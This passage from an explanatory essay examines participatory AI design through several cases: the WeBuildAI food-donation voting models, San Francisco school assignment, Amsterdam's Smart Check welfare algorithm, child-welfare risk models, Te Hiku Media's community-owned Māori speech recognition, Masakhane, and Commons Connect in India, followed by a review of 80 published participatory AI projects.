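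u(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈

Here x₁ might be the driving time, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and β₁ the weight this person gives it. Suppose someone's weights are −0.6 for driving time and 0.9 for poverty, a 60-minute drive and 60 per cent poverty each count as 1, and the other factors are equal. The nearer organisation scores 0.05 and the further one 0.275, so the model would send the food to the further one. The method treats people's judgements as varying at random around these scores, so it can accommodate some inconsistent answers.

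Participants next wrote a scoring rule by hand, and 13 of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons. Fifteen people stayed to the end and chose between their two models without knowing which was which, and ten of them preferred the learned model. *WeBuildAI* reports that, for 14 of the fifteen, the learned models predicted about 83 per cent of their new choices on average and the handwritten rules about 78 per cent. The director of a shelter kept his own rule, although it predicted 76 per cent of his choices and the learned model 90 per cent, because he thought policy should rest on principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. A volunteer who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones decided, while writing her rule, that size should not matter, so a model trained only on her first answers would have preserved a habit she had rejected.

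For each donation, every participant's finished model then ranked all the possible recipients. These rankings counted as votes under the Borda rule, which gives the last of m recipients 0 points, the next one up 1, and the first m − 1. The recipient with the most points came top. All participants but one wanted some groups' votes to count for more than others'. On average they gave 46 votes in 100 to the charity's staff, 24 to recipient organisations, 19 to volunteers and 11 to donors.

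The table shows how this works in an invented case with three pantries, where the members of each group agree with one another. Staff and recipient organisations rank the distant pantry, which is in a poor area, first, while volunteers and donors rank the nearby one first.

| Group | Votes | Distant pantry, poor area | Pantry in between | Nearby pantry, wealthy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 92 | 46 | 0 |
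| Recipient organisations | 24 | 48 | 24 | 0 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 0 | 19 | 38 |
| Donors | 11 | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | 140 | 100 | 60 |

With 25 votes for each group, the three pantries would have tied on 100 points, so the staff's extra votes decide the result. Three employees shared the staff's votes, about 15 each, while the five people from recipient organisations who finished the study would have had about 5 each. Participants justified giving staff more votes by their knowledge of the whole operation. That is a good reason if the vote is meant to pool knowledge, but a weaker one if pantries are entitled to a say in what they get.

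Lee and colleagues ran the combined algorithm on past donations and found that it distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, with no loss of efficiency. Participants considered it fair, and building the models revealed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions. Because the test used old records, it did not show how volunteers and pantries would have responded to the new matches. Dispatchers would also have made the final choice from twelve recommendations shown by the software.

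Lee and colleagues explain that the people who ate the food had no vote because they generally knew nothing about how it reached them, the charity had no contact details for them, and pantry staff could represent their interests. All but one of the participants were white, and the researchers planned to recruit more widely next time.

It is unclear whether 412 Food Rescue went on to use the algorithm in its daily work, but researchers have since reused the data. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) used the models of 18 participants to test ways of inferring how a decision-maker balances different people's interests. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) used the comparisons made by 19 participants. Min Kyung Lee, who led the project, later helped to organise a workshop on public-sector algorithms. In *Emerging Practices in Participatory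 AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025), the workshop's organisers, Saxena, Kahn and colleagues, want the public to help scope a system as well as design it, whereas 412 Food Rescue had settled the scope before participants made any comparisons.

### What a ranking of schools cannot say

San Francisco let families rank as many of its 72 public elementary schools as they liked. From 2011 an algorithm matched children to schools, following the rankings as far as places allowed. Some children had priority, such as the younger siblings of current pupils, and a lottery broke ties. The district hoped for fairer access and more mixed classrooms. By 2018 its board had voted to redesign the system, partly because families of different races and incomes ranked schools differently.

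Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, interviewed parents and studied the district's documents to find out what had gone wrong. They dispute the assumption that people arrive with fixed preferences. Parents had to tour schools and search scattered websites, so those with more time knew more. Well-off white parents described a strong preference among their friends for the same few "best" schools. Families also could not express everything they needed to through a ranking. A family without a car could not seriously consider a school that no bus served. The African American Parent Advisory Council reported that Black pupils met racism even in diverse classrooms. It asked the district to create good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods instead of pushing children out of their communities, but the form had no place for that request.

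Even a carefully run ranking can leave out such a complaint. For example, a district might have two schools, each with 100 places and 100 families living nearby. Hillside has experienced teachers and a science laboratory, and Riverside has neither.

1. The district asks every family to rank the two schools. It translates the form, extends the deadline and helps anyone who gets stuck.
2. Ninety of the Riverside families most want their own school to improve, which is not an option on the form.
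3. Hillside is an hour away by bus, so all 100 Riverside families honestly rank Riverside first.
4. The algorithm gives all 200 families their first choice.
5. The district reports complete success, and the board sees no reason to spend money on Riverside.

The rankings would have looked the same if all 100 Riverside families had been happy with their school. Organisers can test a form for this fault by asking whether someone with a complaint would fill it in differently from someone without one. The food charity's comparisons fail the test too, because a pantry manager who thinks her clients need higher wages more than surplus bread will still send the bread to the poorer area. Delgado and colleagues note that critics call a process "pseudo-participation" when people can only select or evaluate options that others have defined.

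Rankings do carry some information about supply. If Hillside were closer, many Riverside families might rank it first, and the district would see that demand. But if few families choose a school, the district may close it instead of improving it. San Francisco gave priority to children from the areas with the lowest-performing schools. Most of those eligible got their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools. Robertson and Salehi add that the schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

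Robertson and Salehi suggest asking families how much they value things such as closeness or a language programme, letting them comment on the order of priorities, and holding public discussions about what the system is for. In their example, Riverside families would have given high weights to both closeness and good teaching, and the district could have noticed that no school offered both. Citing *WeBuildAI*, they accept that collecting preferences can build trust where participants have fairly equal power. That description fits the charity's staff, donors and volunteers better than its clients, who had no part in the project.

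### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, officials did receive the main complaint in writing, and they carried on. They had serious reasons to want a new way of choosing which welfare applicants to investigate. More than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, yet investigators could demand bank records or visit homes unannounced, and the process might delay payments people needed. Officials also hoped to spare people debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains.

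Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and marked those that seemed to need a closer look. The city forecast that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. The newsrooms Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw obtained the model and the city's documents, and gave their account in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

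Claimants had reason to be wary. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and had used an algorithm to build risk profiles. The scandal came to light in 2019, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam had also sent officials to the home of every welfare applicant until 2007.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, advised the city on welfare. Staff presented the Smart Check algorithm to the council in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate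 because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, also records objections that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on people's data without transparency or democratic control.

The two sides were partly counting different things. If 3 per cent of 1,600 applicants, roughly the number in the later pilot, were dishonest, the city would score about 1,550 honest people to find 48 dishonest ones. But the city was looking for any serious error, honest or not, because honest errors also lead to debt. That was a reasonable aim. Still, Smart Check could only refer people to an investigator, and someone who has misunderstood a form probably needs help with the form more than a visit from an investigator.

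The city removed age and other variables that might discriminate, and continued with the project. Its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consultants Deloitte had all approved it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported it. "There was too much emotion in that group," he said. The city promised in *Researchworthiness*, a public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, that an employee would check every flagged application before anyone investigated it, and that people would make the final decision. Officials could also point to bias in the existing process, since caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreigners. Van der Vliet answered that the council had always called that process discriminatory.

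### Bias that changed direction

The first tests of the model went badly. The table draws on the newsrooms' article and on Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which analysed results the city supplied.

| Stage | Whom it wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, tested in 2022 | Men (by 14 per cent), people without Dutch nationality (by 30 per cent) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often) |
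| Corrected model, same test | Men, with the gaps by nationality almost gone |
| Live pilot, 2023 | Women (by 22 per cent) and Dutch nationals |

The model had been trained on about 3,400 past investigations. To correct it, the team gave less weight in training to non-Western applicants with serious errors and more weight to Western applicants with serious errors. The team did the reverse for applicants without errors.

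Which group the model treated worse depended on the measure. Of every 100 applicants without Dutch nationality, the first model flagged 53, about 18 of them wrongly. Of every 100 Dutch applicants, it flagged 35, about 14 of them wrongly. The city wanted to spread needless investigations evenly, so it compared the 18 with the 14, and on this measure the model treated foreigners worse. But flagged Dutch applicants were more likely to have done nothing wrong (40 per cent, against 33 per cent of flagged foreigners). If applicants in one group make serious errors more often than those in another, narrowing the gap on the first measure tends to widen it on the second. The correction also unintentionally widened the gap between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and other applicants.

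The pilot ran in spring and summer 2023, with real consequences for applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and that it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. More than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants, so the threshold for flagging someone was probably too low. That would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias had reversed.

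The city's research site gives a more favorable account. It says the model seemed to do better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model, which a fair comparison would need. Lighthouse Reports published its figures, so readers can at least check them.

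In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. He later said he "would have found it very difficult to justify" continuing with a biased algorithm. The elected city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, pointed out that stopping was also a decision to return to caseworkers with biases of their own.

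According to the city's research site, the Participation Council's concerns contributed to the end of Smart Check. The concerns did shape the model, and Groot Wassink's reason for ending it resembled one of them. But he acted twenty months after the council's letter, and only after the pilot had produced bad figures. If the figures had been good, the city would probably have kept Smart Check, and the council would still have objected to scoring every applicant to find a few frauds.

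In January 2024, two months after Groot Wassink stopped the project, the city abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that the council system was not working properly. The decree (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) does not mention Smart Check, and nothing in it suggests a reprisal. The city promised a new arrangement and said it would consult organisations representing claimants in the meantime. Van der Vliet and other advocates had wanted attention to different problems: benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in a person's circumstances, and the distrust they met from officials.

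### What parents and caseworkers asked for

American child protection agencies investigate reports of abuse and neglect, and can remove children from their homes. Some use predictive risk models, which estimate from government records how likely a family is to harm a child, mostly to help staff decide whom to investigate. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) discussed these models with 35 people in seven online workshops. Most participants were parents whom an agency had investigated or caseworkers. The researchers worked independently and asked whether agencies should use the models at all, whereas those in an earlier study, run with an agency, had asked about particular design choices. Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 8 were neutral and 5 agreed.

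Many participants traced their views to what an agency had done. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency then investigated her and took her child. She expected the models to increase surveillance of Black, Brown and poor communities. Two parents wanted data that would help advocates check what agencies claim about families. Staff had faced different problems and asked for different things. A caseworker and an administrator proposed software that would tell teachers, and others legally required to report suspected abuse, when not to report. Caseworkers feared that if they overruled a high score and a child died, the agency would blame them.

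The head of a private agency, who had been in foster care herself, said the data was "measuring the system," because if a family had six past cases, the agency had failed to help it six times. Several people therefore wanted to use the records to evaluate agencies instead of parents.

Participants disagreed about using predictions to offer help. Some liked the idea of directing childcare, housing or money to families who needed it. Others warned that an offer from the agency could lead to an investigation, so parents would hide their difficulties. A questionnaire that listed "support services" would probably have shown plenty of demand, but not the condition that the support should come from someone who could not take the parents' children. Some participants also suggested giving families the money that agencies spend on models, or abolishing the child welfare system.

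These explanations are stronger evidence that past contact influenced people's views than a difference between two survey groups would be, because people described the events themselves. But 13 participants were recruited through an organisation for affected parents, and many worked as advocates, so they had probably thought more critically about agencies than other parents had. Later groups could also read what earlier ones had written. Few participants had grown up in foster care, and some who had might have wished that an agency had stepped in sooner. People who had contact with an agency also reached different conclusions. One official who had been investigated thought that a model with the right data could reduce caseworkers' bias while larger reforms were under way.

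### Who could change the goal, the weights or the decision to go ahead

| Case | Who could change the goal | Who could change the weights | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue | The charity | Participants, for both the factors and each group's votes | The charity |
| San Francisco schools | The school board | The district, while families could only order their own lists | The school board |
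| Smart Check | City officials | City staff, who dropped some variables on the council's advice | The alderman and the elected city council |
| Child-welfare models | Agencies and lawmakers | Agencies and developers | Agencies and lawmakers |

The food charity's participants had by far the most control over weights, which suited them because they broadly shared the charity's aim. Such control would have been worth much less to the Participation Council, which objected to the whole Smart Check experiment. Removing age from Smart Check met one of the council's other objections, but not this one. The council could only advise, an arrangement Arnstein called placation.

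Affected people have stopped projects without formal power to do so. In St Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised and blocked an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system. Boston dropped software for setting school start times after residents protested, although the software's designers had tried to reduce racial disparities. Protest takes time and allies, and usually comes after officials have committed to a project. Officials may also put off consulting the public because they fear what people will say. Most of the eight British civil servants and practitioners interviewed for Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026) described colleagues who were afraid to open their work to public and media scrutiny.

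Stapleton and colleagues point to American local laws that require elected representatives to approve surveillance technology before an agency can use it. Amsterdam's elected councillors learned of the Smart Check pilot only in the month it was due to begin. If the Participation Council's letter had automatically triggered a vote, the councillors would have debated in the spring of 2022 whether to score welfare applicants. That was a year before the model processed its first live application.

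## Language and planning tools that communities own or govern

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to Smart Check, but the city owned the system and decided its future. Some communities have instead built tools themselves and kept control of the data. A Māori radio station in New Zealand did this with speech recognition. African researchers have worked together on machine translation for languages they speak, though they share the results with anyone. In India, villagers use a planning tool that belongs to a non-profit organisation, but they can overrule it.

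### How a radio station taught a computer Māori

In 1867 New Zealand's parliament made English the main language of teaching in state schools for Māori children, and for decades many teachers punished pupils for speaking Māori. About 90 per cent of Māori schoolchildren could speak the language in 1913 and 26 per cent in 1953, according to the government website NZHistory. Campaigners later took their case to the Waitangi Tribunal, which examines claims that the Crown has broken its 1840 treaty with Māori. In 1986 the tribunal agreed that the language was a *taonga*, or treasure. Its five recommendations were not binding, and the Crown followed them to varying degrees (Mahelona, 2022, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*).

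Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a radio station in Kaitaia, in the Far North, and belongs to five local tribes. According to the station's own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), its digital work started with two resolutions that elders and other native speakers passed at a meeting in May 2013. The station had thousands of hours of recordings, many of people speaking Māori as their families had spoken it at home. Transcribing these by hand was so slow that Te Hiku decided to train a computer to do it.

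A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with accurate transcripts. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* recounts how Te Hiku explained the project to elders and recorded them reading phrases aloud. Te Hiku also needed recordings from children, middle-aged people and learners, so in 2018 it appealed to the public. In ten days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) quotes Te Hiku's promise to them: "We look after it, but you still own your audio." Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project, thought only a Māori organisation could have collected so much. The Afrikaaps model planned after the Ocean View workshops would need a similar effort.

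Engineers usually judge a speech recognition system by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Te Hiku cut this rate from 27 to 10 per cent as it increased its training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours and adopted a newer type of model, according to *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024). *Māori text to speech model spurns big tech’s values* (2026) gives the system's accuracy as 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for bilingual speech.

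### A better score and a lost pronunciation

Owning the system also let Te Hiku decide when it was good enough to release. One version tended to lose text when a second person began to speak. The engineers largely fixed this, and the error rate fell. But the station's language specialists read the new transcripts and found that the model no longer reliably spelled words spoken with a northern pronunciation. Most Māori speakers pronounce "wh" like an f, while many native speakers in the Far North pronounce it like an h. They say "hakarongo" for *whakarongo* (to listen) but spell it the same way as everyone else. The new version sometimes wrote *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

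The team suspected that the fault came from the 930 hours of English it had added to improve bilingual transcription, since the model had learned from words such as "happy" to write an h for every h sound. It then added about 90 hours of Māori with plenty of regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between Māori and English. Te Hiku released the model only after this solved the problem. It would have accepted another new fault, in which the model confused two tense markers, because the sentences were grammatical with either one.

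A company with customers across the country might well have released the version with the lower error rate, since it would have served the average user better. That version would have served native speakers from the tribes that own Te Hiku worst. Framing power let the station treat a regional pronunciation as a condition of success, without having to weigh it against the average error rate.

### Guardianship instead of ownership

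The recordings were valuable to companies, and Birhane and colleagues report that the community had to take deliberate steps to keep companies from obtaining them. Māori involved in the project argued that sharing the data would let businesses with no connection to the language shape its future. They wanted Māori to build any technology that used the data and to benefit directly from it.

Te Hiku wrote these conditions into a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The station looks after the recordings for the people they came from and does not claim to own them. It decides requests for access according to Māori custom and requires any benefit to go back to the source. The licence also covers partnerships with outside agencies, according to ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Under Te Hiku Media's published terms, people who upload audio to its transcription service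 remain guardians of that audio and decide whether the station may use it to improve the service.

An ordinary open-source licence would let anyone reuse the data, including Māori. Te Hiku replies that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open-source technology, partly because colonisation held back their ability to develop it. It says that releasing everything would mean "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". Te Hiku seems right about who could make the most of a large speech dataset. A drawback of Te Hiku's licence is that a Māori student with a good idea has to ask permission from people she may not know. Te Hiku does want people to use the data, and compares locking it away to keeping a relic in a museum.

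The licence is one application of Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge, wherever it is stored. Ordinary data sovereignty means that data is subject to the laws of the country where it is stored, which gives Māori little protection from a government that once suppressed their language. Supporters of the Indigenous principle cite Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises a right to control traditional knowledge. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports a workshop in which the technologist Amber Craig compared today's data and AI systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers claimed other peoples' land.

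In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network of researchers and practitioners, published the CARE principles to spell out what such control involves:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of the data.
- **Authority to control:** they should be able to govern how others collect and use it.
- **Responsibility:** people who work with the data should show how they support Indigenous communities.
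- **Ethics:** Indigenous people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

The alliance meant CARE to accompany FAIR, an earlier set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. If Te Hiku had put its 310 hours online for anyone to download, it could have satisfied FAIR completely while giving up most of its authority to control the data.

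The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), edited by Jason Edward Lewis, asks for more than control of data. It grew out of two workshops in Hawai‘i in 2019, and its contributors do not claim to share a single view. Their guidelines ask developers to begin with a particular place and community, build reciprocal relationships, and answer to that community for the results. They also ask developers to recognise that all computing reflects the values of some culture, and to apply ethical standards to the whole chain of production, including the mining of minerals for hardware. Te Hiku meets the first of these requests unusually well, but no speech system that runs on ordinary commercial chips can easily meet those ethical standards for its hardware.

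### Masakhane and the risk of sharing

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, is an online community that works on African languages. Most of these languages have too little digital text for the usual machine translation methods. More than 400 people from over 20 countries took part in the projects that Birhane and colleagues describe. Participants needed no qualifications and had no fixed roles, so the same person could translate sentences, help build a model and then judge its output. Participants voted on meeting agendas, which were public.

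The translation project produced 46 benchmarks for later researchers to measure their systems against, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. As at Te Hiku, having speakers as evaluators matters because they can tell whether anybody would say a translation, whereas an automatic score can show how closely it matches a reference text.

Masakhane shares its work openly, and Birhane and colleagues warn that a company could use that work to improve a product without supporting the speakers who did it. In time, people might treat that company as the authority on African languages. But openness also helped several hundred people with little money build on one another's work across a continent. A guardianship licence might have slowed them, and it is hard to say which tribe, state or association would have been the guardian of 39 languages.

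Two licences from 2025 offer a compromise by letting small local developers work freely while setting stricter terms for those who can pay. The South African company Lelapa AI and its collaborators released a set of isiXhosa recordings under the Esethu licence, which aims to return some of the value of commercial use to the community and fund more data collection. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, developed at the University of Pretoria, gives users in Africa and other developing regions easier terms than users in rich countries, who are expected to give something back. Enforcing either licence will be difficult for a volunteer network, which would have to notice when a company breaks the terms, prove that its model contains the data, and pay for a lawyer.

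### Commons Connect and the village well

Commons Connect helps Indian villages decide which wells, farm ponds and small dams to request public money for. A non-profit foundation based at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi makes the tool, and local charities have been testing it. The money was to come mainly from India's rural employment guarantee scheme. Staff interviewed for *Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools* (Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino, 2026) said they had started by asking why that money reached villages so unevenly. One answer was that some village meetings never took place, and local elites dominated many of those that did.

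The tool works in four steps:

1. The foundation's data scientists apply machine learning to satellite and environmental data, to map wells and ponds and follow changes in rainfall, crops and tree cover.
2. "Landscape stewards", usually young people from the area, visit each settlement and add what residents tell them, such as whether a well needs repair, who can use it, and the caste and income of each household.
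3. Residents discuss the combined picture and agree on proposals.
4. The tool turns the proposals into a project report, which goes to the village council and then to the *panchayat*, the local government for a group of villages.

The second step adds information that satellite images don't show. One steward gave the example of a place where Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, official categories that include India's most excluded communities, have two wells. The Other Backward Classes, who are also disadvantaged but less so, have ten. A map of all twelve would suggest the place has plenty of wells. Many farmers have too little land for their own well, so it also matters whether a well is private or shared.

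The stewards gained most clearly, because they learned to read maps and prepare reports that only experts used to write. People in outlying settlements, many of them from lower castes, gained a chance to speak, because the stewards came to them instead of expecting them at a meeting up to 2.5 kilometres away. Ganapathy and colleagues do not show that anyone gained a well, and they say their findings are not conclusive evidence of equity. They spoke to 58 people, including 25 community members and 18 stewards, and acknowledge that the most marginalised villagers had little voice in the study. The foundation also put the researchers in touch with the charities that arranged their visits, so they may have met few people who disliked the tool.

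Ganapathy and colleagues argue against technocracy, meaning the treatment of political decisions as technical ones. If the tool marks a spot as the most suitable place for a well, the choice looks neutral even though it determines who gets water. The tool's data may also reflect the inequality that the tool was meant to reduce. The staff therefore trained people to doubt the tool and treated its results as advice. One steward put the gap between the tool and conditions on the ground at 10 to 20 per cent, and said that when the two differ they follow the villagers, who "know their village much better".

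This is a good rule for deciding who needs water, but a riskier one for deciding where to dig. If the data show no groundwater under a settlement, its residents could lose their turn to a dry well. Following "the villagers" can also mean following those who speak most confidently, which is how the elites came to dominate the meetings. The staff member who said that a technical reason was not enough to reject a demand added that they also consider how reasonable the demand is, so in practice staff probably use each kind of knowledge to check the other.

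Ganapathy and colleagues conclude that the AI may have contributed less than the visits and the training. There were no villages where stewards made the same visits with a paper map, so nobody can tell how much the AI added. If a paper map would work nearly as well, the foundation could spend more of its money on stewards.

### Money and computing from outside

Villagers have some power over what Commons Connect recommends, though they do not own it. Te Hiku's tribes own their station but depend on others to pay for much of its work. In 2019 the New Zealand government awarded it $13 million for Papa Reo, a platform for Māori and other languages (announcement carried by Scoop). Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Papa Reo as a seven-year project to let smaller Indigenous communities build speech tools and keep their data, so its funding should end about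 now. The business ministry, MBIE, also gave Te Hiku a two-year contract worth $999,999 from October 2023 to study how Māori language tools could support work on climate change (MBIE, *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*).

The organisation's radio work also relies on public money. Te Māngai Pāho, the state agency that funds Māori broadcasting, lists up to $850,000 for Te Hiku's regional news service. In 2026 the agency's reorganisation of Māori news alarmed the tribal stations. According to The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Māngai Pāho’s vision for Māori news*, their national network, chaired by Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, considered going to court over a possible loss of funding before the government's budget added $48 million for the sector. A minister could therefore weaken the archive's guardians by cutting their funding, without changing their licence. Arnstein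 recognised that citizen control has the same weakness.

Practitioners have two good replies. First, Mahelona, who works at Te Hiku, explains that money from a treaty claim over the radio spectrum used for 4G phones paid for its speech recognition research. On this view, Māori were receiving a share of something they had a right to, and owed the state no favours in return. That strengthens their case for the next grant, though a government may still refuse to pay it. Second, a community that controls its data can change suppliers. Te Hiku kept its recordings when it moved from Mozilla's speech software to Nvidia's.

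A newer project at the University of Waikato depends even more on gifts. Te Taka Keegan and colleagues built a synthetic voice that speaks Māori in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, using thousands of sentences recorded by a local expert on the language. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* reports Keegan's view that Māori should take responsibility for building their own technologies. Yet the project gained momentum from an unrestricted Google award that nobody had applied for, according to the Waikato Herald. A Wellington company then donated a year of website hosting and computing. Google apparently asked for nothing in return, but the team cannot control when such gifts arrive, and someone will have to pay for hosting and computing after the first year.

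### Who speaks for the community?

Keegan is discussing guardianship of the voice with the recorded speaker's three tribes. He says it "needs to sit with them" and does not want the university to keep it. Te Hiku answers to its five tribes through trustees. In 2026, Google instead worked with the government's Māori language commission, Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, to improve how Google Maps pronounces place names (Tukaki, 2026, in *#tereo*).

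A national commission is a sensible partner for a national map, but it may favour a standard form of the language. In *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori led sovereign AI* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026), Keegan says that much of the richness of Māori lies in its dialects. If a map offers only one pronunciation of each place name, it may be the wrong one for the people who live there. Keegan responds to the problem of representation by claiming less, and describes his approach as looking after his own backyard first and setting an example for others.

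A smaller community is easier to represent, but its members still differ. About 84 per cent of the members of Te Hiku's tribes live outside the Far North. Five to seven specialists and engineers review each new version of the speech model, and they aim to promote the sound of native speakers as something for learners to aspire to. Elders endorsed the station's purpose, and many learners probably share it. But a tribal member who grew up in Auckland and learned Māori as an adult might prefer a tool that is less strict about how she sounds, and it is not clear where she could raise this.

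Birhane and colleagues warn that the word "community" can hide differences in power. If the foundation gave Commons Connect to the Indian village councils, the people who already dominate council meetings would control the map, the household records and the list of proposals. A lower-caste family at the edge of the village could be better off with an outside owner that sends stewards to every settlement than with a local owner that does not.

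The foundation tries to address this by keeping a digital record of each group's demands, so that villagers can hold officials to account when they ignore those demands. This could help if someone with authority over the council reads the record and the families who made the demands can use it. At the time of the fieldwork, the project report was available only in English, and stewards still needed help from staff to interpret some of the data. Ganapathy and colleagues also say that ownership and control of the data will need more attention as the project grows. Their concern is reasonable, because a record of which caste asked for what could embarrass an official or expose a family to its neighbours.

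### When companies get the language anyway

A guardianship licence protects only the collection it covers, and companies can look for recordings of Māori speech elsewhere. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, some of it in Māori. Te Hiku responded with an essay, listed in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, that called Whisper "another case study in Colonisation". A company could also pay Māori speakers to record new material. Since Te Hiku promised contributors that they still owned the audio they recorded for it, some might be free to sell those recordings too.

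Te Hiku has tried to reduce how much content it gives away. According to its history, Google's terms allow the company to create new works from content that people upload, which could include training models. In 2021 the station released Whare Kōrero, an app through which tribal broadcasters can publish programmes and control access to them. But most of their audience is on the large social media platforms, so the broadcasters still post there and try to draw people to the app. Leaving the platforms would protect the recordings better but do less for the language, because fewer people would hear it.

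The station's best defence may be that its tools work better for the people it serves. A general model trained on whatever Māori is online probably has few examples of "hakarongo" to learn from, and its makers may never notice that it gets the word wrong. That advantage could shrink as general models improve. If they became good enough, many Māori speakers would probably use them because they come with the phone, and Te Hiku's standards would then apply to a tool that fewer people used. The station could still refuse to share its archive, but to influence other systems it would need customers who demand better or a law that requires consent. Copyright offers limited help because it can protect a recording but not the language spoken in it.

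## What reviews of participatory AI projects found

Te Hiku Media decided what its speech recogniser was for, who could use the recordings and when a version was good enough to release. Participants in AI projects seldom decide any of these things. Delgado and colleagues checked 80 published projects for this kind of influence, and other researchers have since done the same with other sets of projects.

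### Eighty projects, mostly consultation

Delgado and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery and the proceedings of three leading AI conferences. They kept papers that described using participatory techniques to design an AI system, and left out papers that only recommended or criticised participation. For each project they asked why it involved people, what those people could influence, who they were and how they took part. They rated the answers on a scale of four modes: organisers can consult people, include them in discussing existing options, collaborate with them on new options, or let them own the project and decide how it runs.

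| Feature of the project | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Organisers collected preferences or values, for example in interviews | 68 |
| Organisers met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Participants influenced the model, for example its objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Participants helped to set the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
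| Community members took part from start to finish | 3 |
| Participants could rule out AI | 0 |

The two groups of eight may overlap, so between 10 and 20 per cent of the projects let people change the model or its purpose. In the rest, people mostly commented on a design whose main features other people had already decided. The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers whose participants rejected AI at the first meeting would probably have had no AI system to write a paper about.

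Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the 23 paper authors they invited. Seven worked in universities, three in companies, one in a non-profit organisation and one in the public sector. Many had wanted to give participants more power than they did. One company researcher said that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree because a token event can take the place of a serious one.

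Some teams that were short of time used substitutes for the people they wanted to hear from. Actors played patients in the design of a health counselling bot, and teachers played children in a project on educational robots. On other teams, design specialists talked to participants and passed on what they had heard, so the people who wrote the algorithm hardly met any participants. A third substitute was a model trained on each person's choices, like the models at the Pittsburgh food charity. One interviewee compared this kind of modelling to "trying to hit a moving target", because participants' priorities had changed by the end of the exercise.

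How useful a stand-in is depends on the question. A teacher may know well when children get bored but know much less about what they hide from teachers.

### Has anything changed since?

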